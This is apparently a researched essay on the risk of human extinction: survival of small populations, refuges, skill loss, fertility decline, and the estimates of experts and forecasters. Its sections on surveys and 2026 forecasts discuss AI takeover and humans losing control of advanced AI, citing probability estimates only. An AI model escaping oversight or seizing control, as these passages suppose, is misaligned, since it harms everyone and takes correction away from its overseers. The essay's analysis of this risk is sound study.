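The last column, which follows Rodriguez's method, makes groups of ten look safest because it gives a family of ten the same chance of dying out as a city of 100,000. If each isolated group of ten had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting, the chance that at least one of the 80,000 would last would be about 8 percent. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance, at least one would almost certainly last. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

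The Overcoming Bias commenter found a case in which scattering survivors makes them less likely to last. If a group's chance of lasting is its size divided by 10,000, then 5,000 people living together have a 50 percent chance. If they split into ten groups of 500, the chance that at least one group lasts is only 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). The calculation leaves out local disasters, which would favour spreading out.

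Groups of ten would not have to stay apart, however. A 40-kilometre walk takes a day or two, although the survivors would not know which way to go. Rodriguez thinks they would meet at rivers, roads and ruined cities while looking for supplies. They could also light fires on hills or build simple radios, as prisoners of war did in the 1940s. For her estimate, she assumes that people look for each other and that no ocean or mountain range separates them. Survivors who feared infection might hide from strangers, but she thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would do so for a whole generation.

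### Rodriguez's estimates

Rodriguez asked how likely a collapse of civilisation is to lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She described the chances in words, and *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) records the numbers she attached to those words.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
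| 50 percent | 4 billion | None | Below 0.01 percent |
| 90 percent | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and severe climate change | 1 to 10 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and temporary climate change | 10 to 30 percent |

She puts the point at which extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without other damage.

Rodriguez's case for survival starts with what she calls the grace period, when people could live on food and goods left over from before the disaster. It would be short if half of humanity survived, but much longer for 800,000 people, who would need only about 180,000 tonnes of grain a year, or roughly three large shiploads. She calculates that existing stocks could in theory feed them for hundreds of years, even if the disaster had destroyed 55 percent of supplies. The food would spoil long before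 it ran out, and much of it would be far away, but they would have several years to learn to farm and fish. One to two billion people already live by small-scale farming, and she assumes that at least a tenth of them could carry on without outside supplies.

Her estimate of 10 to 30 percent for the third case is much higher than her calculations imply. If the 800,000 survivors formed 80 groups and each had a 90 percent chance of dying out, the highest figure she considers plausible, the chance of losing all of them would be about 1 in 5,000. Most of her estimate must therefore account for things the calculation leaves out, such as a danger that threatens every group at once.

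Some readers thought she was too pessimistic. One commented that killing half the population would also halve the need for food, and that the survivors could keep the best half of the farms, oil wells and power stations. The Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor. Another replied that frightened workers might stay home during such a deadly pandemic and halt industry, and that hungry people might then hunt edible wild animals to extinction.

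War is a more serious objection. Rodriguez expects that if civilisation collapsed after half of humanity had died, fighting over supplies would reduce four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. That would kill at least 97.5 percent of them, which is hard to reconcile with her view that a 99 percent chance of losing any one group is implausible. She thinks survivors without working industry would struggle to use weapons of mass destruction. But one commenter pointed out that some groups might regain control of such weapons before anyone restored law or diplomacy, and might want revenge. Another thought most of the danger would come from future arsenals that included millions of nuclear weapons and billions of drones built to hunt survivors.

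Rodriguez calls her analysis a first step and says she spent about an hour on some parts of it, including the part on scattered groups. She also left out extinction after a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, report that she expects technology to recover within a couple of thousand years at most, which is short compared with the time between natural disasters large enough to threaten the species. The population could recover sooner. At 2.2 percent a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, 300 people would become eight billion in about 800 years. At the slower rate she gives for early farming societies, it would take about 1,800 years.

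### Islands and food without normal sunlight

Some places could support far more than a few hundred survivors. The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island nations as refuges from nuclear winter and other disasters that block sunlight. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu looked most promising. New Zealand's main food exports contain about 3.9 times as much energy as its own people eat. If a severe nuclear winter cut production by 61 percent, the food normally exported would still supply about 1.5 times the energy they need.

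The main weakness of these refuges is that they depend on trade for things other than food. New Zealand's farmers rely on imported machine parts and, since the country's only oil refinery closed in 2022, on imported diesel. Without these imports, yields would fall well below those in the calculation. Boats full of refugees could also overwhelm a small country, or bring the disease it was trying to keep out. But even if New Zealand could feed only one person in a hundred, more than 50,000 people would survive there, ten times the conservation biologists' target.

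Other researchers have looked for foods that need little sunlight. Florian Jehn and colleagues calculated in 2024 that within 9 to 14 months of a nuclear war, seaweed farms in tropical seas could produce the equivalent of 45 percent of humanity's food demand, including seaweed used for animal feed and fuel. People could eat much less of it directly, because seaweed contains too much iodine to make up most of a diet. Factories could also feed natural gas to bacteria and harvest the protein. One study estimated that such factories, if built around the clock, could supply 7 to 11 percent of the world's protein needs by the end of the first year.

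Small groups of survivors could collect wild seaweed, catch fish and plant potatoes, though they could not build protein factories. But a commenter on Rodriguez's work points out that the crops that could tolerate a nuclear winter in the tropics now mostly grow far from the tropics, so somebody would have to carry the seed thousands of kilometres in time to plant it.

### Losing skills

Survivors would also have to pass on what they learned. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that small populations gradually lose difficult skills because most pupils never become as good as their teacher. In a large population a few pupils will surpass the teacher, and the next generation can learn from them. In Henrich's model, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

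−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α is how far a typical pupil falls short of the best teacher, β is how widely pupils differ and N is the number of pupils. A skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). For an easy skill with an α four times as large as β, about 30 people are enough. For a harder one with an α eight times as large, it takes about 1,700.

His example was Tasmania, which rising seas separated from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's several thousand people had far fewer kinds of tools than mainland Aboriginal people. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and largely stopped eating scaly fish more than 3,000 years ago. Rodriguez mentions a claim that one group forgot how to make fire, but historical accounts conflict, and some describe Tasmanians making it.

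Other anthropologists dispute Henrich's explanation. Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited the food available to them. With plenty of seal and wallaby, they had less reason to make fishing gear and may have given it up by choice. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the evidence linking population size to tool complexity is weak in general, and that Henrich's model depends on learners being able to identify and copy the most skilled person.

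Whichever side is right, the Tasmanians lived in isolation for roughly 400 generations with a population close to the conservation biologists' threshold. Colonists' violence and disease nearly destroyed them in the nineteenth century, but their descendants still live on the island. Tasmania is therefore better evidence that a few thousand people can last than that they will die out because they lose essential skills. The people of Flinders Island, a much smaller island to the north, did disappear about 4,500 years ago.

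Survivors of a modern disaster would have books, metal tools and examples of machines to copy. Rodriguez thinks the most useful knowledge is also the most widely shared. A small group might not know how to do brain surgery, but someone would remember that germs cause disease.

### Slow decline through low fertility

Humanity could also shrink to a small population without a disaster, if people had too few children. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculate that the species could die out by 2394. They found that the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44 fell by 7.5 percent between 2019 and 2024, and assumed that it would fall by another 7.5 percent every five years while death rates at each age stayed the same.

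| Year | World population |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.1 billion |
| 2074 | 7.6 billion |
| 2124 | 2.8 billion |
| 2174 | 363 million |
| 2224 | 17 million |
| 2274 | 273,000 |
| 2324 | 1,694 |
| 2394 | 0 |

Using United Nations data instead moved the date to 2430. Swanson and Tayman think the end could come around 2359, sooner than their main projection, because by then nobody under 65 would be left to look after the old.

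The arithmetic is correct, but it extends a five-year trend for 370 years. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, according to the accompanying estimate. If that number fell in proportion to the ratio, it would be about 0.5 by 2124 and 0.1 by 2224. South Korea, with one of the lowest national birth rates ever recorded, had 0.72 in 2023. Extended backwards, the same trend would give women about 11 children each in 1924, roughly twice the real figure.

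Extinction comes quickly in such projections almost entirely because they assume that fertility never stops falling. The United Nations expects women to have about 1.84 children on average in 2100. If that number then stayed constant, and replacing the population took 2.1, 10.3 billion people would take about 3,700 years to dwindle to fewer than 1,000.

Demographers have made this kind of mistake before. In the 1930s Enid Charles calculated that if birth and death rates continued to fall, the population of England and Wales would drop from about 40 million to under five million in a century. The population is now more than 60 million, partly because of a baby boom that few expected and partly because of immigration. Swanson and Tayman consider a similar recovery implausible today, and countries with very low birth rates have indeed rarely returned to replacement level for long. A much smaller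 world population is therefore quite possible.

Extinction, though, would require every community to stop having enough children. Some religious groups, such as the Amish in North America, still have large families. If one person in 10,000 belonged to communities that grew by 1 percent a year, those 800,000 people would have about 32 million descendants by 2394. Their children might leave or adopt other people's habits, but those who stayed would make up a growing share of all births. This would slow the general decline, an effect that can't appear in a projection that treats humanity as one uniform population.

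The palaeontologist Henry Gee expects extinction within 10,000 years. According to Swanson and Tayman, his reasons include women's greater freedom to choose, better contraception, the cost of raising children, climate change, dependence on a few crops and humanity's low genetic diversity. He also notes that every other hominin has died out. These are reasons to expect a smaller or more vulnerable population, but they don't determine a date for extinction. Birth rates can change completely within two generations, so nobody can extend today's trend over the next 400 generations.

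Swanson and Tayman calculate that even if nobody had been born after 2024, the last people would not die until around 2134. They suggest that humanity would "effectively" be gone by 2089, when everyone would be at least 65, but they also project that about 2.3 billion people would still be alive in 2084. People would have decades to look for a treatment for infertility, although after about 2070 hardly any women would be young enough to bear a child.

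## Expert surveys and forecasts of human extinction

Models of famine, disease and small populations each cover one part of the danger, and nobody has a reliable way to combine them into an estimate of the total risk. Researchers have therefore asked people for their own estimates. These range from almost zero to almost 100%, partly because people were answering different questions.

### Estimates before 2022

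In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at 30 percent, based partly on the doomsday argument. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that "our present civilisation" had no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. He is often quoted as giving those odds for humanity, but his estimate also covers a collapse that leaves a billion people alive. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the risk of existential catastrophe below 25 percent. He set no end date, and his figure covers more than extinction.

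In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19 percent. They gave 5 percent each to superintelligent AI and to weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, 4 percent to war and 2 percent to an engineered pandemic. They gave wars a 30 percent chance of killing at least a billion people, so they distinguished between enormous death tolls and extinction. But people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

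In 2020, Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. AI accounts for more than half of that risk, at 1 in 10, while he gives nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. He gives no separate estimate for nanotechnology, although nothing had happened since 2008 to show that the Oxford participants were wrong about it. Writers often misreport Ord's figure, as they do Rees's. For example, a revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls it the probability of human extinction.

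### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 to see whether well-informed people would come to agree if they argued for long enough. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*). According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament lasted four months and rewarded people both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written.

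The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, so some of the "extinctions" in these forecasts would leave survivors, who might recover. The first row of the table shows the medians for all causes together, from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In each of the other rows, the experts are specialists in the danger that row covers.

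| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2% | 12% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Engineered disease | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. For nuclear war, the ratio is about 1 in 50 for superforecasters and 1 in 15 for experts. For AI, it is about 1 in 5 for superforecasters and 1 in 4 for experts. Both groups thought humanity was much more likely to survive a nuclear catastrophe than one caused by AI. Consistent with this, RAND did not find a plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

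The experts and superforecasters remained far apart, although Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring them together. Individuals differed even more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of estimates for extinction by AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

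The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the medians were 40 and 30 percent. Much of the disagreement was evidently about how soon AI would become dangerous.

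### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. All had published in one of six leading AI journals and conferences during the previous year. The survey asked each researcher one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

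| Probability that this outcome will result from | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

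The second row should not be higher than the first. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group did. Naming a particular cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

It is also impossible to tell how much of the 5 percent refers to extinction, because a respondent who expects machines to take permanent control but leave people alive could give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die.

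The medians were the same in 2022, when Grace and colleagues asked the first two versions of the question. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, carried out another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

### Warnings and forecasts in 2026

In October, a *Lancet* commission rated nuclear war and malicious AI as having "extinction potential". It relied on expert opinion and superforecasters because it had no past human extinctions to model. It measured the other 15 threats by the years of healthy life they could take away. According to Dockrill, it left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they were so unlikely this century. The rating therefore means that a threat could kill everyone and that the commission did not consider it too unlikely to include.

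Anderson reports that the commission's figures for extinction by AI, 0.4 percent from superforecasters and 3 percent from specialists, come from the 2022 tournament, so the commission's report is not independent support for them. Participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The commission's co-chair, Natalia Kanem, called the risk of extinction "non-zero", which doesn't indicate how large it is.

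Anderson also reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at greater than 10 percent. Spread evenly, that is a hazard rate of just over 1 percent a year. The tournament specialists' estimate of 3 percent by 2100 is about 0.04 percent a year, so the two estimates are much further apart than they look. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic the day Hubinger wrote this, accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

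Hubinger was unusually specific. As Scribner notes, some people use "doom" to mean the death of everyone, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in 2025 of a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could mean many things short of extinction. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the risk at 10 to 20 percent in August, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

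Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned about loss of control rather than extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *‘Sock puppets’* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. People could survive a takeover, and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, has guessed that one would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. On that guess, a 40 percent chance of takeover would mean a 10 percent chance of extinction.

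The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel about the chance of a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert sees a 2 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert sees a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and a 15 percent chance of one from any cause. If a quarter of AI catastrophes led to extinction, as the tournament's experts seemed to think, rapid progress would mean about a 2.5 percent chance of extinction by AI.

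*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports the views of 272 AI experts in late 2025, uses "catastrophic" in a much weaker sense. An outcome qualifies if it causes a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in financial losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. The experts gave each of 18 AI risks, out of 24, more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual.

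The next table lists the main estimates. Only Leslie, the Oxford participants and Hubinger estimated the chance that everyone would die. The Metaculus figure of 5% comes from *The Economics of p(doom)*, and AI accounts for about three of the five percentage points.

| Date | Who | Event | Time span | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Leslie | Extinction | Five centuries | Personal judgment | 30% |
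| 2002 | Bostrom | Existential catastrophe | No limit | Personal judgment | At least 25% |
| 2003 | Rees | End of present civilisation | By 2100 | Personal judgment | At least 50% |
| 2008 | Oxford conference | Extinction | By 2100 | Informal poll, median | 19% |
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Personal judgment | 17% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | Tournament, median | 1% |
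| 2022 | Experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | Tournament, median | 6% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI | No limit, or 100 years | Survey, medians | 5–10% |
| March 2026 | Metaculus, a public forecasting site | Extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | Mean of users' forecasts | 5% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | Panel, medians | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
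| August 2026 | Hinton | "Doom" | Not stated | Personal judgment | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Personal judgment | Over 10% |

### Who chooses to answer

People worried about extinction may be more likely to answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, using a question adapted from the survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among the researchers. In February 2026, 59 people at a conference for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median probability of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. One of them put the probability of extinction alone below 10 percent.

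Critics suspect the same bias in the survey by Grace and colleagues, because only 15 percent of the people contacted took part. AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It also paid respondents, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was still 5 percent.

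That is a good answer to the charge that alarmed researchers produced the result. It also shows that many respondents had studied the subject little, since "very little" thought meant, for example, being unable to remember thinking about it at all. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Experts who saw AI as an agent that people can't control gave higher estimates than those who saw it as a tool that people can. Reading more about the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also read more about them.

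Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title mostly on questions about the next year or so, for which predicting little change is usually right. This habit helps in forecasting elections and wars, but it could mislead them about a technology with no precedent.

A large number of answers is not always a large amount of evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question that AI researchers had answered. Kauk cautions that the models' answers probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts. People also read one another's estimates, so some of the agreement between them may be repetition.

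### How wording changes the answer

Small changes in a question's wording can change estimates enormously. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the tournament's organisers in which two groups of college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The group shown examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

People seldom deal with probabilities below 1 percent, and many probably say "5 percent" when they mean that something is unlikely but worth mentioning. A scale that includes one in a million reminds them that much smaller answers are possible. It may also lead them to answer too low, by suggesting that extinction is about as unlikely as being struck by lightning. Many respondents probably had no particular number in mind before they were asked, so neither version of the question is a truer measure of what they believe.

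AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people, but their forecasts still depend on how a question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked them when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116.

These effects distort low estimates more than high ones. Wording might change a 20 percent answer to 10 or 30 percent, but it can change a 1 percent answer to one in 100,000.

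### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasts of human extinction cannot be tested the way weather forecasts can. Over hundreds of days, weather forecasters find out whether their 10 percent chances of rain come true about a tenth of the time. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Survival would also provide very little evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose you think a forecaster who gives a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 and another who gives 6 percent are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives to 2100, the probability that the first was right should rise only from 50 to about 51 percent.

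Superforecasters' records don't solve this problem. A person needs to make thousands of forecasts before anyone can tell whether events they call one-in-a-thousand are that rare, and most forecasters have answered no more than a few hundred questions.

Researchers can instead check the same people's forecasts of nearer events. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a more worried group, three-quarters of whom thought advanced AI had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to outcomes as bad as extinction. This group did better, and its median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate.

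This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 0.4 percent, which presumably depends partly on how soon they expected powerful AI. But predicting a test score is very different from predicting what a powerful machine will do or whether people could stop it, so a forecaster who is right about the speed of progress may still misjudge the danger.

### Ord's figures and the need for a number

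David Thorstad, who doubts that the present danger will be brief, also questions whether it is as great as Ord thinks. In a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*, he argues that Ord gives too little evidence for several of his estimates, including the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. He also describes a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable", in which the estimated risk is tiny where scientists can study a danger closely, as with asteroids, so people who expect catastrophe attribute most of the risk to the dangers that are hardest to check.

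Ord's estimates fit this description. AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen technologies and a remaining category of other man-made dangers account for about 98 percent of their sum. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and all natural disasters make up the rest. Thorstad's observation means that almost none of the one in six rests on measurements. It doesn't prove that the estimates are too high, because new technologies are harder to study than asteroids but could also be more dangerous.

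Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. He gives numbers because a phrase such as "serious risk" can mean one in ten to one reader and one in 10,000 to another. When he states a number, critics at least know what they are disagreeing with.

AI Impacts defends such surveys with the more practical argument that a government deciding whether to restrict a technology already relies on some estimate of its danger, even if nobody writes the estimate down. The AI Impacts surveys also refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, whether the right figure is 5 percent or 1 percent.

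Some decisions don't require a precise estimate of the risk. A 1 percent chance of losing today's eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1 percent chance amounts to eight million. Either would justify inexpensive precautions such as better surveillance for new diseases. For expensive measures, it can help to ask what level of risk would change the decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes this approach, examining how high a probability of catastrophe society should accept in return for the faster economic growth that AI might bring. A government that would halt AI development at a 5 percent risk of extinction but not at 1 percent would still have to choose between the experts' estimates and the superforecasters'.
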